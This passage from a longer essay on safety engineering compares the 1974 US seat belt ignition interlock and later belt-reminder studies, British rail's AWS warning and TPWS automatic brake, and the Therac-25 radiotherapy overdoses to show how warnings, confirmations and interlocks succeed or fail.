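| 1972 | None | 23% |
| 1972 | Light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973 | Light and buzzer | 28% |
| 1974 | Ignition interlock | 59% |

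The buzzer made almost no difference to belt use, while the interlock roughly doubled it. The gap was larger for wearing the lap and shoulder belts together, at 7% in the 1973 cars and 48% in the 1974 cars. Some of that gap may be due to belt design. In the rental study, the interlock cars had a shoulder belt that drivers could not detach from the lap belt, and the 1974 models may have differed from older cars in the same way.

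A larger NHTSA survey in 19 cities found similar rates of belt use, about 28% in 1973 cars and 67% in 1974 cars. But use fell as the cars aged, because many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock. They never formed the habit that NHTSA had hoped for. Even in Robertson's survey, about two in five drivers of nearly new cars with the interlock were unbelted, although it was supposed to prevent unbelted drivers from starting the car.

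*Optimizing Seat Belt Usage by Interlock Systems* (Turbell, Andersson and colleagues, 1996) quotes a March 1974 assessment in which NHTSA expected belt use to decline. Proper use was then at or below 60%, and the agency thought even that figure "probably optimistic" because more people would learn over time that they could disable the system and how to do it.

### Why the interlock lasted 14½ months

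Manufacturers had only six months to prepare, according to The Detroit Bureau, a motoring news site, and NHTSA introduced the interlock without adequate field trials. The 2004 National Academies study describes the sensors that detected passengers as unreliable. According to Turbell and colleagues, the basic sensor is a contact that responds to a certain load on the seat, and luggage can set it off. A driver with a heavy parcel on the passenger seat might therefore have to buckle it in before the car would start. A failed interlock can also strand someone who is wearing a belt, whereas a failed buzzer only deprives the driver of a warning.

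The interlock also acted at the wrong moment. In a later General Motors survey, 70% of drivers said they buckled up after starting the car, so an ignition interlock obstructs them even though they intend to wear a belt. It prevented an unbelted driver from letting the engine idle or moving the car a few metres into a garage. The belts of the time were awkward and fitted badly, no state required people to wear them, and many drivers felt that the interlock infringed their freedom.

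Many drivers complained to their representatives. The Autopian's *It's Still Too Easy to Disable Seat Belt Reminders in Modern Cars* quotes a claim that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", President Nixon's dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him. Members of both houses made angry speeches. On 27 October 1974 President Ford signed a law that barred NHTSA from requiring a seat belt interlock or a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Manufacturers could still choose to install either. NHTSA had planned to require the interlock for 24 months, but dropped the requirement after 14½.

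The replacement was a light and a chime, each lasting four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical basis for that length. NHTSA tested an eight-second version on rental cars at Phoenix airport, where 13.1% of drivers left the terminal wearing lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder. The difference was not significant. The chime still remained the federal minimum for decades.

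Public resistance became a legal consideration too. In 1979 a federal appeals court ruled that NHTSA "cannot fulfill its statutory responsibility unless it considers popular reaction". The agency still cites the ruling in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025), its latest full rule on reminders. The court reasoned that without public cooperation, nobody can be sure that a safety system will protect anyone. The interlock supports this view, because it gave no protection in cars whose owners had cut the wire.

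NHTSA returned to passive restraints, but some of those also came to depend on the driver. General Motors attached one automatic belt to the door so that closing the door would put the belt around the occupant, but most people unlatched it to get out and then used it as an ordinary belt. The industry eventually settled on air bags with manual belts.

Laws did more than either device to get people to wear belts. Observed use rose from about 14% in 1984 to 75% in 2002, and the National Academies committee attributes most of the rise to state belt laws and well-publicised enforcement. In 2002, use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver for being unbelted and 69% in the others, nearly all of which allowed a fine only if police had stopped the driver for another reason. Belt laws are administrative controls, near the bottom of the hierarchy, but unlike the interlock, they lasted. Many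 people had disliked the idea of both. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over measures that "force" behaviour, whether by an interlock or by fines.

### A less intrusive interlock

Engineers have since designed interlocks that avoid some of the old objections. In 2012 Congress repealed the eight-second limit and allowed NHTSA to accept interlocks as an alternative way to meet certain safety standards. General Motors then offered one on some 2015 fleet vehicles. It let the engine start but kept the car in Park while the driver or front passenger was unbelted.

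According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, IIHS tested this gearshift interlock on 32 Maryland drivers who had recent tickets for not wearing a belt and did not know what the study was about. IIHS compared the interlock with a reminder that chimed three times for seven seconds each, at least a minute apart. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that in the second week, drivers with the interlock were belted for 89% of their travel and drivers with the reminder for 69%.

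This 20-point gap overstates the effect, because the groups already differed in the first week, before one of them switched to the interlock. That group went from 85% to 89%, while the group that kept the reminder fell from 77% to 69%. The change in one group minus the change in the other is

(89 − 85) − (69 − 77) = 12 percentage points.

A third of that difference comes from the rise with the interlock, and the rest from the decline with the reminder. Six of the 16 drivers in the interlock group sometimes got around it.

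In *Human Factors Research on Seat Belt Assurance Systems*, Bao, Funkhouser and colleagues (2020) tested two designs on 48 part-time belt users. One blocked the gearshift, and the other held the car below 15 mph. Each driver spent a week with the system off, then two weeks with it on. Unbelted driving time fell by about 14.4%, and the reduction was similar for both designs. Eight drivers cheated, mainly by buckling the belt first and sitting on it, or by waiting until the gearshift block timed out. All eight were among the drivers who most needed the system, since they had worn belts for less than 90% of their driving time in the first week.

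Swedish researchers had found a similar pattern in a 1995 opinion survey of almost 6,000 people, described by Turbell and colleagues. In the survey, 49% agreed that a car should not exceed 30 km/h while the driver is unbelted, and 70% agreed with lights and buzzers. Among those who seldom or never wore a front belt on rural roads, 77% opposed the speed limit and 55% opposed even the buzzer. Turbell's group proposed that a new interlock should be unnoticeable to anyone who wears a belt, and that bypassing it should be harder than fastening the belt.

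Timed interlocks are less annoying than permanent ones but easier to evade. Slashdot's *Some New Chevrolet Models Temporarily Won't Move Until Teen Drivers Buckle Up* describes one that Chevrolet announced in 2019 for teenage drivers. It blocks the gearshift for 20 seconds and then lets the car operate normally. A teenager can wait out the 20 seconds without buckling up, so it works more like a delay with a message than like the 1974 interlock.

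### Can a persistent warning match an interlock?

IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019) reports that interlocks did not beat every reminder, although IIHS had expected them to. In the trial, 49 part-time belt users with recent citations each drove two cars, one week per car, and the researchers combined the results with those of the gearshift trial. Compared with the intermittent chime, belt use was 30 to 34% higher with each of three systems: a BMW reminder that sounded for 100 seconds, a Subaru reminder that sounded until the person buckled up, and a prototype interlock that limited the car to 15 mph. It was only 16% higher with the gearshift interlock.

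The difference between the two interlocks suggests that duration matters as much as the type of control. The gearshift interlock acts once, before the car moves, and a driver who gets past it can drive unbelted for the rest of the trip. The speed limiter and the Subaru reminder continue for as long as the person stays unbelted. Pressing a button doesn't dismiss them, as it would a confirmation prompt, and the obvious way to end the annoyance is to buckle the seat belt.

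A long reminder also corrects faults of the short one. Drivers in the 2004 study said they ignored the eight-second chime, could not hear it over the radio, or had forgotten it by the time they were backing down the driveway. In Wogalter's model of how warnings work, the old chime often failed at the first steps, before the stage of persuading the driver. David Kidd, who led the IIHS study, said that "many people simply forget to buckle up" and that a persistent reminder works well for them. People who strongly dislike belts can defeat both an interlock and a reminder by buckling the belt behind their back.

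The speed limiter could also slow the car in traffic by mistake, whereas a false alarm from a reminder is only irritating. Two participants reported that the car slowed suddenly because the system registered groceries or other objects as an unbelted passenger, much as parcels could trigger the sensors of 1974. Two felt that a sudden slowdown had almost caused a crash.

Still, the trial does not prove that the two controls are equally effective. With so few drivers, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. A week is also too short to show whether people get used to the noise, and belt use with the intermittent chime had fallen between the first and second weeks of the earlier study. All the participants drove borrowed cars, and a buzzer had also looked effective in borrowed cars in 1973. The effect measured in people's own cars is more modest. On some model-year 2000 vehicles, Ford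 introduced a reminder that chimed and flashed on and off for up to five minutes. A study at two locations in Oklahoma found belt use 7% higher in these vehicles than in late-model Fords without the reminder.

Drivers may oppose interlocks less than they did in 1974. In *Consumer acceptance of enhanced seat belt reminders, a gearshift interlock* (Kidd and Singer, 2019), participants briefly drove with three reminders and three interlocks. They thought the interlocks would increase belt use more and, to the researchers' surprise, found them no less acceptable than the reminders. People might like an interlock less after living with it for years than after a short test drive. In an earlier national telephone survey cited by Bao and colleagues, 44% supported an ignition interlock and 51% supported one that blocked the gearshift or limited speed. Support was lower among people who did not always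 wear a belt.

### The current US rule

NHTSA chose the persistent warning in its 2025 rule, which requires a light that stays on until the driver and the outer front passenger have buckled up, and a sound in two phases. The first phase lasts at least 30 seconds after the car starts. The second sounds whenever the car is travelling at 10 km/h or more with an unbelted person in one of those seats. For the rear seats, the rule requires a visual signal of at least 60 seconds at the start of a trip, and a light and sound if somebody unbuckles during the trip. NHTSA says a good system must be noticeable enough to make people act, but not so intrusive that they disable it or the public rejects it.

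About 93% of 2022 models already exceeded the old minimum, with an audible front-seat warning of at least 90 seconds, which IIHS requires for its top rating. Motor1's *This Startling Statistic Is Why Seatbelt Reminders Have Gotten So Annoying* reports that nearly 70% of the 2025 models IIHS tested earned that rating. IIHS calculated that if longer reminders increased belt use by 34% in every vehicle on US roads, they would save 1,489 lives a year. NHTSA expects the new front-seat requirements to save 22, but it counts only the improvement over what new cars already have, which probably explains much of the difference.

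About 92% of people in front seats wore belts in 2022, but IIHS notes that only half of the front-seat occupants killed were belted. Front-seat belt use has levelled off in recent years, even as long-lasting reminders became common in new cars. Many older cars without them are still on the road, so it is too early to say how many of the remaining unbelted drivers a reminder can get to buckle up.

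NHTSA set a deadline of September 2026 for the front seats and September 2027 for the rear. Manufacturers objected that they would have 15 months to validate new software for all their models, when a single model usually takes 24 to 36 months. They warned of untested faults and delayed launches. In an interim rule of April 2026, NHTSA accepted the argument and moved both deadlines to 1 September 2028. This gives manufacturers more than three and a half years from the original rule, compared with the six months they had in 1973.

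## British trains: a warning the driver cancels and a brake that acts alone

British trains have a warning device that looks as strict as the seat belt interlock of 1974, but the driver can cancel it. As a train approaches a signal that is not green, a horn sounds in the cab, and if the driver does not press a button within about two seconds, the emergency brakes stop the train. Pressing the button cancels the horn and the automatic braking but does not slow the train, so the driver still has to decide what to do. After several collisions in which drivers had pressed the button and then run past a red signal, the railway added a second device that brakes without first giving the driver a chance to cancel.

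### How the horn and the button work

The first device is the Automatic Warning System (AWS). The government chose it as the national standard in 1956, in response to the 1952 collision at Harrow and Wealdstone.

About 183 metres before a signal, the train passes over two magnets between the rails. The first, a permanent magnet, always triggers the system. The second is an electromagnet that has power only while the signal is green. If the train detects the electromagnet within a second, a bell rings and the driver doesn't have to do anything. Otherwise, a horn sounds. When the driver presses and releases a button, the horn stops and a black disc on the desk changes to a pattern of yellow and black spokes, known as the sunflower. The pattern stays until the next magnet, as a reminder that the last signal was not green.

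The designers made some failures safe. If the electromagnet loses power, the driver hears a needless warning horn at a green signal rather than a false all-clear bell at a red one. Holding the button down does not cancel the warning, so a driver can't disable it by wedging the button in place, as factory operators did with the spring-loaded switches that Norman describes. The Great Western Railway had guarded against the same trick decades earlier with a lever that reset the warning device only when the lever sprang back up.

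AWS is a forcing function, but it only forces the driver to acknowledge the warning. It will stop the train if the driver has collapsed, but not if the driver presses the button and then fails to brake. In Wogalter's chain of steps, the press shows at most that the driver noticed the horn. AWS therefore resembles a confirmation prompt with a time limit, where the train stops if nobody responds.

*Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS* (McLeod, Walker and Mills, 2005) quotes the railway writer Adrian Vaughan on the 1930s forerunner of AWS: "No-one ever thought that the driver would ignore the warning."

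### Purley and Watford

Before a fatal collision at Purley, south of London, in 1989, a driver repeatedly cancelled the AWS warning without braking and passed a red signal at high speed. On British railways, a yellow signal means the next signal is red, and on busy lines a double yellow comes one signal earlier. A driver who passes a red at speed has therefore usually passed at least one caution signal, and the AWS horn sounds at each one.

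On 8 August 1996, a passenger train from London approached a red signal at Watford at about 68 mph. The driver had acknowledged two warnings but braked too late, and the train stopped 203 metres past the signal, across a junction. An empty train doing roughly 50 mph ran into it. One passenger died and 69 people were injured. Stanley Hall, another experienced railwayman whom McLeod and colleagues quote, said it seems "inconceivable" that a driver would acknowledge warnings and then brake too late, but that it happens.

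The error behind Watford was common, though its consequences were unusual. In the industry's incident data for 1996 to 2002, the most frequent cause of a signal passed at danger (the railway's term for running past a red) was that the driver failed to respond to the caution signal before it. McLeod and colleagues explain that in these cases the driver cancels the warning correctly but misjudges the situation and does not brake.

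### Cancelling without thinking

McLeod and colleagues investigated these errors for the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the industry's safety body. Of the 277 drivers they surveyed, 155 (56%) said they had at some time cancelled an AWS warning "automatically". Most of these drivers said it had happened only a few times, and about 2% said it happened daily. People may not notice or remember what they do without thinking, so the true share could be higher.

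The researchers also obtained data from on-train recorders for 11 horns. In seven cases, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn started, presumably after seeing the magnet on the track ahead. In the other four, the driver took an average of 0.60 seconds to respond, with a range of 0.49 to 0.89. McLeod's group took this speed as a sign of a highly practised or anticipatory response.

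This evidence is thin, because the recordings cover only one driver on one route on one day. An early press does not prove inattention, since a driver who has already seen a yellow signal has no reason to wait for the horn. The driver's next action is also hard to interpret. Three of the cancellations led to braking, while five accompanied or preceded acceleration. Accelerating after a warning is usually legitimate, for example when the horn concerns a speed limit that the train is well below. The recorder therefore shows the same button press whether or not the driver has understood the warning.

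On a crowded suburban line, trains run so close together that a driver may meet yellow signals all day and acknowledge hundreds of horns, usually without any consequence. With such repetition, drivers become habituated to the horn and are likely to press the button automatically. The brakes would still apply if a driver failed to notice the horn and did not press the button, but a driver who silences the horn by reflex loses that protection.

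As a hypothetical example, a driver who hears 200 horns per shift and works 200 shifts a year presses the button 40,000 times a year. If the driver then responded correctly 99.99% of the time, they would still fail four times a year. Real drivers do much better than this, but they must do so on every shift.

### One horn for many hazards

The horn sounds the same for a double yellow, a single yellow and a red signal, although a double yellow may call for gentle braking and a red for an immediate stop. The railway later added magnets for permanent, temporary and emergency speed restrictions and for certain level crossings, and these all trigger the same horn and the same sunflower display.

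More than three-quarters of the drivers in the survey had met an AWS magnet they were not expecting, and 16% had been confused about what a warning meant. About a third of the sites that confused them involved the extended uses, as did around a fifth of the reasons drivers gave for cancelling warnings automatically. One driver said that a horn for a temporary speed limit seems less important than one for a restrictive signal.

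McLeod and colleagues describe the resulting mistake as a mode error, in which a person misreads the situation and does what would have been right in a different one. In one of their scenarios, a magnet warns drivers of a change from a 90 mph limit to a lower one. Trains on this route never get above 60 mph before that point, so their drivers cancel the horn every day and rightly do nothing more. One day the signal just before the magnet is yellow, because the next one is red. The driver hears two horns close together, cancels both, and sees the same sunflower as usual, although it now stands for the signal as well as the speed limit. If the driver takes it for the everyday speed warning, the train reaches the red signal too fast to stop.

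McLeod's group examined 20 such scenarios, built mainly from conversations with drivers, and marked which of 18 risk factors might be present in each. Uncertainty about what a warning referred to and expectations about the route ahead were each marked as possibly present in 14 scenarios. Warnings with more than one possible meaning and warnings that needed no action were each marked in 13. The researchers concluded that the railway should assume the extended uses had increased the risk of driver error. Their model explains how the extra horns could cause errors, but it can't show how many they caused, because the researchers did not measure how often any scenario occurred and simply treated more factors as more risk.

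The drivers valued AWS and suggested that the network would be less safe if the system covered only signals. An extra warning may well help with the hazard it announces while making other warnings less reliable, and drivers can notice the help more easily than the harm. Among other changes, the researchers proposed removing speed changes that trains were too slow to need, so that the horn would no longer sound there. They also suggested enforcing permanent speed limits with an automatic brake instead of AWS, which would replace a warning with an engineering control.

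### A brake that does not ask

The automatic brake is the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It uses two pairs of transmitting loops on the track, which are live only while the signal is red. One pair lies at the signal and triggers the emergency brake on any train that crosses it, whatever its speed. The other pair lies 50 to 450 metres before the signal and triggers the brake only if the train is going too fast.

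The first loop of the trap starts a timer on the train, which runs for 0.974 seconds on a passenger train. If the train reaches the second loop before the time is up, it is going too fast, and the emergency brake comes on. With loops 20 metres apart, the highest speed that avoids the brake is

20 m ÷ 0.974 s ≈ 20.5 m/s ≈ 46 mph.

Engineers set the limit by choosing the distance between the loops, so a 60 mph trap needs loops about 26 metres apart. Freight trains brake differently and use a 1.218-second timer, which lowers their limit to about 37 mph when the loops are 20 metres apart.

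TPWS does not prevent a train from passing a red signal. Its purpose is to stop the train before it reaches a point where it could hit another one. Whether it succeeds depends on the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed:

distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

The system's stated performance assumes that a train can slow at 12% of the acceleration of gravity, or about 1.18 m/s². At that rate a train needs about 180 metres to stop from 46 mph, 480 metres from 75 mph and 850 metres from 100 mph, not counting the time the brakes take to build up. A train that goes through the trap at just under 46 mph without triggering it, and then passes the red signal, will stop roughly 180 metres beyond the signal, which is safe if the railway keeps that stretch clear. A train doing 100 mph will not stop in time even if the trap triggers its brakes 450 metres before the signal.

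The standard layout works up to about 75 mph. In 2001 roughly a third of the network allowed higher speeds, and some of the fastest trains could not brake as hard as the calculation assumes. The railway has added a third transmitter further out at around 400 high-risk signals, so the layout there works up to about 100 mph.

TPWS also has an override, because drivers sometimes need to pass a red signal with the signaller's permission, such as when the signal has failed. A button suspends the brake at the signal for about 20 seconds on most passenger trains, but doesn't affect the speed trap. A separate switch, out of reach of the driver's desk, isolates the system. If the driver forgets to turn the system back on, it comes back on automatically the next time someone shuts down and reopens the desk. Drivers therefore rarely override TPWS and have to prepare to do so, whereas they routinely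 cancel AWS in response to a noise.

Drivers can also misunderstand why the automatic brake has acted. McLeod and colleagues describe another scenario in which a driver passes a red signal and TPWS stops the train. The driver doesn't notice the TPWS light, assumes that AWS has braked for no reason, resets the equipment and drives on towards the danger. On the original control panel, the same lamp flashed for both systems. A later version has separate indications for a red signal, excess speed and AWS.

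The original speed traps at the ends of station tracks often stopped trains that were going slowly enough. A train could take so long to cross the first loop that the timer ran out and restarted, and the second loop then stopped the train. As a temporary fix, the railway told drivers to pass these loops at 5 mph. At that speed, trains could not coast to their normal stopping place, so drivers had to apply power near the buffers, which arguably made a collision more likely. Shorter loops solved the timing problem, but the traps at buffers still cause many unnecessary stops.

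### The cost of the cheaper system

Purley and other collisions of the late 1980s had first led British Rail to plan a stronger system, Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which supervises a train's speed continuously and brakes if the train can no longer stop in time. An assessment in 1994 put the cost of installing ATP at £600 million and the benefit at 2.9 lives saved a year, with each life valued at £3 million to £4 million. On those figures, the benefit would be worth about £9 million to £12 million a year and would take some 50 to 70 years to cover the installation cost. This estimate leaves out maintenance, which would lengthen the period, and avoided injuries and damage, which would shorten it. British Rail gave up the national plan, and it and its successor, Railtrack, developed TPWS instead.

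Rail unions and representatives of crash victims campaigned for ATP. In 2000 the engineer David Davies estimated that TPWS would be about 70% effective against the accidents that ATP would prevent. At that rate, about 0.9 of the 2.9 deaths a year would remain. The real figure might be higher, because TPWS is weakest at high speed, where a collision is likely to kill more people. Davies still judged TPWS a good solution for 10 to 15 years.

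The railway began trials of TPWS in 1997, but the regulations requiring it did not take effect until 2003. In between, collisions that ATP could have prevented killed seven people at Southall in 1997 and 31 at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. At Southall, the express's AWS was also switched off, so the driver had no warning horn, and the operating company had not told the signaller that it was off. Both crashes happened on a main line that British Rail had equipped with ATP as a trial, so equipping a route was evidently not enough to protect every train on it. A national ATP programme would also have taken years, and might not have saved all 38 people.

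The public inquiry into the two crashes reported in 2001. It accepted TPWS as a fairly cheap stopgap and urged that nothing delay the system intended to replace it, the European Train Control System (ETCS).

### Collisions since 2003

In the years that followed, very few people died in accidents that ATP would have prevented and TPWS did not. RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* describes 13 years without a fatal train accident, between Grayrigg in 2007 and Carmont in 2020. Both were derailments, the first caused by faulty points and the second by debris on the track, so a system for enforcing red signals would not have prevented either. By contrast, Watford, Southall and Ladbroke Grove had all happened within little more than three years. This is a large improvement, but fatal collisions are too rare, and too much else changed on the railway, to credit all of it to TPWS.

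Drivers still pass red signals. RSSB counted 306 cases in 2024/25, 6% more than the year before, and the number had been rising for four years. Its measure of the resulting risk was 52% of the 2006 level, although it is fairly volatile. TPWS was already in place by 2006, so its installation can't explain the fall since then. ORR, the rail regulator, also reported more signals passed at danger in 2024/25, but a relatively stable number of high-risk events.

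On 19 June 2026, a train from Corby to London ran into the back of a stationary train near Elstow, south of Bedford. Its driver died and more than 160 people were injured. According to early findings from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), reported in Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow*, the train passed a red signal at about 58 mph while accelerating. It had reached about 76 mph when the driver first braked, some 10 seconds before the collision, and it hit the stationary train at about 50 mph.

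These figures suggest that an automatic emergency brake application at the red signal would have stopped the train before it reached the other one. The train slowed from 76 to 50 mph in 10 seconds, a deceleration of about 1.16 m/s², and covered roughly 280 metres in that time. Before that, it would have travelled at least a couple of hundred metres while accelerating from 58 to 76 mph. Braking at the same 1.16 m/s² from 58 mph, it could have stopped in about 290 metres. TPWS protects only the signals where the railway has installed it, and the interim findings do not establish whether this was one of them, or why the driver passed the red signal.

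AWS's role is also uncertain. Five days after the crash, RAIB could not say what indication the driver had received, according to Vibe 107.6's *Train driver who died in crash that injured 100 passed red signal*. Turner (2026), in *RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning*, reports that the driver acknowledged a warning and the train kept accelerating. If that is right, the accident began much as Purley did. But Turner places the warning after the red signal, whereas AWS normally sounds before one, so the full investigation needs to confirm the sequence.

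Turner also reports that the train in front had stopped because an AWS warning wrongly sounded at a green signal, and that another train of the same type received a false warning there in the following weeks. If so, a false alarm linked to an automatic brake would have stopped a train on a main line, where its safety depended on the next driver obeying a red signal.

### The successor and slippery rails

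ETCS gives drivers their instructions in the cab and supervises the train's speed up to the point where it must stop. The main line at Elstow still used lineside signals 25 years after the inquiry recommended ETCS. The system already controls the Cambrian lines in Wales, where a different weakness has appeared.

An automatic brake removes the need for the driver to respond, but it still needs friction between wheel and rail. In 2021, TPWS did not prevent a collision at Salisbury, where a train slid on slippery rails under full emergency braking. RAIB's *Report 08/2026* (2026) concerns a collision near Talerddig on 21 October 2024. A train approaching a passing loop on this mostly single-track route ran past its stopping point and hit an oncoming train, and one passenger died. RSSB notes that the rails offered low adhesion, meaning that the wheels had little grip.

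In September 2026 RAIB opened a preliminary examination of another problem on the Cambrian route, a "wrong side failure" of the ETCS control system near Welshpool. Railway engineers use this term for a fault that leaves trains less protected rather than stopping them.

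## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine: interlocks replaced by software and error messages

The maker of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, left out protective hardware that an earlier model had carried and relied on software instead. Operators could clear many of the software's error messages with one key. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

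### Two beams and a turntable

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25, and 11 hospitals and clinics used one. The machine accelerated electrons and treated tumours near the skin with the electrons themselves, using magnets to spread the narrow beam over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the electrons struck a target that converted their energy into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times as strong as electron mode did.

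The equipment for both modes sat on a turntable, which rotated the right parts into the beam's path. A third position held a mirror and a light that showed the operator where the beam would fall. If the machine produced the X-ray current while the target and filter were out of the way, the concentrated electron beam reached the patient directly. That beam could deliver many thousands of rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation) to a small spot in less than a second. A typical treatment dose was about 200 rads, and 500 rads over the whole body kills about half of the people exposed.

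The earlier Therac-20 had the same two modes and hazard. AECL and a French partner, CGR, had built it by adding a computer to a machine already used in hospitals, and they kept the old machine's interlocks. Separate circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam and could block the beam regardless of what the program did. AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25, whose program moved the turntable and also checked its position.

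AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983 but excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and did not justify the figure.

### What operators learned to do with error messages

In the original design, the operator set up the machine by hand in the treatment room and then typed the same settings at a console outside. The program allowed treatment only if the two sets matched. Operators complained that the typing took too long, so before the first delivery AECL let them copy the settings by pressing the return key. This made the check less like a comparison of two separate entries and more like a confirmation prompt that operators could clear with a quick series of keystrokes.

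When the program detected a fault, it stopped the machine in one of two ways. A "suspend" required a complete reset. A "pause" kept all the settings, and the operator could resume by pressing "P" for "proceed", up to five times before the machine forced a reset. Some messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them.

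Such messages were routine, and a therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine produced about 40 malfunctions attributed to a low dose rate. One operator whose patient received an overdose later testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, much as train drivers came to cancel the warning horn by reflex. Pressing "P" was a reasonable response given what she knew. Most of the messages had nothing to do with patient safety, and she had learned in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

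### The accident at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after an operation to remove a tumour from his back. His prescription was 180 rads in electron mode. The operator was experienced and typed quickly. She entered "x" for X-ray out of habit, since most patients received X-rays. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e", and pressed return several times to keep the other settings. The screen showed the settings as verified and the beam as ready, so she pressed "B" to turn it on.

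The machine stopped after a moment and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. A sheet on the side of the machine explained the code only as a "dose input 2" error. According to the dose display, the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, so she pressed "P" to give him the rest. The machine stopped again with the same message.

The patient was lying in a shielded room when he felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key, and he felt a shock in his arm. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He reached the door and pounded on it. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription, over an area about a centimetre across. He lost the use of his left arm and both legs,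 and died of complications five months later.

The cause was a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of tasks running at the same time. When the operator first reached the bottom of the screen, one task read the "x" and began to prepare an X-ray beam. This included setting several magnets, which took about 8 seconds. The task should have checked for corrections throughout, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first magnet. If the operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within the 8 seconds, this task did not detect the change, but the task that positioned the turntable did. The machine therefore combined the X-ray current with the turntable position for electrons, while the screen showed the electron treatment the operator wanted.

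Someone who typed slowly would never trigger the fault. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing it, and one reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The centre put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same quick correction while treating a man with skin cancer on his face, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. She heard him moaning over the repaired intercom and ran in. He died three weeks later. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with her to retrace her keystrokes and practised until he could type fast enough to produce the malfunction at will.

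### Why the message could not have protected the patient

Malfunction 54 would have misled even an operator who studied every message. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The dose display wrongly indicated an underdose because the beam had overwhelmed the ion chambers, which measure radiation. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on software safety, that AECL had expected to use the messages only during its own development work. In Wogalter's model, this warning failed at the stage of understanding, whether or not habituation had already weakened the operator's attention.

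A clearer error message would have come too late for the second Tyler patient, who received a fatal dose from a single burst. The "P" key may have done more harm in an earlier accident at Hamilton, Ontario, where the operator pressed it four times because the display showed "no dose" after each attempt. An AECL technician estimated the total dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. If all five attempts delivered the same amount, the first gave 2,600 to 3,400 rads, more than ten times a typical treatment. Without the key, the patient's injury might have been much less severe, but she would still have received an overdose.

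A better error message could have helped protect the next patient. The Tyler staff did not understand the code, found the machine's calibration normal, and went on treating people with it for the rest of the day.

### The same fault on a machine with interlocks

The Therac-20's program contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, which used a Therac-20 to train students, fuses and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class started, then stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the fault. The protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so no patient was in danger.

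This comparison is unusually direct because the two machines shared both the hazard and the programming error. It also shows that a good interlock can hide a software fault. The Chicago machine had been blowing fuses since the university acquired it, but nobody had traced the failures to the program because they were only a nuisance. When AECL reused parts of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25, it carried over faults that the old hardware had made harmless.

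### Six overdoses and a second fault

Leveson and Turner describe the following accidents. The doses are estimates, and simulations at different clinics gave widely varying results.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rads | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads | Died of cancer; would have needed a hip replacement |
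| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Survived with minor disability and scarring |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads | Died of the overdose |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 rads | Died of the overdose |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads | Died of related complications; already had terminal cancer |

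A different error caused the last accident. During set-up, the program checked the turntable only if a counter was not zero. It added 1 to the counter on each of several hundred passes. But the counter was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. At Yakima, the operator gave the "set" command just as the counter returned to zero, while the turntable was still in the position for the mirror and light. The beam came on at full strength with no target in place. The turntable's interlock was part of the same program whose errors it needed to catch.

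More than a year earlier, after the Hamilton accident, a consultant hired by the clinic had recommended a separate sensor to verify the turntable's position. In November 1985 the Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau requested an independent interlock. It also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to suspend treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing "P". AECL installed no independent interlock and only reduced the permitted retries from five to three. Four of the six overdoses followed. A position interlock would probably have prevented the last of them, but it might not have prevented the two at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator had chosen but the current was wrong.

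AECL had attributed the Hamilton accident to a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switches and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. The physicist at Yakima later cited this claim to explain why the staff had not suspected the machine when their first patient developed burns.

### The repairs

AECL's first response to the Tyler accidents was to tell hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and disable the switch underneath. This was a crude physical control that prevented the quick edit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that AECL's letter did not describe the defect or explain the hazard. After the second Yakima accident, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and that advice remained in effect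 until August 1987.

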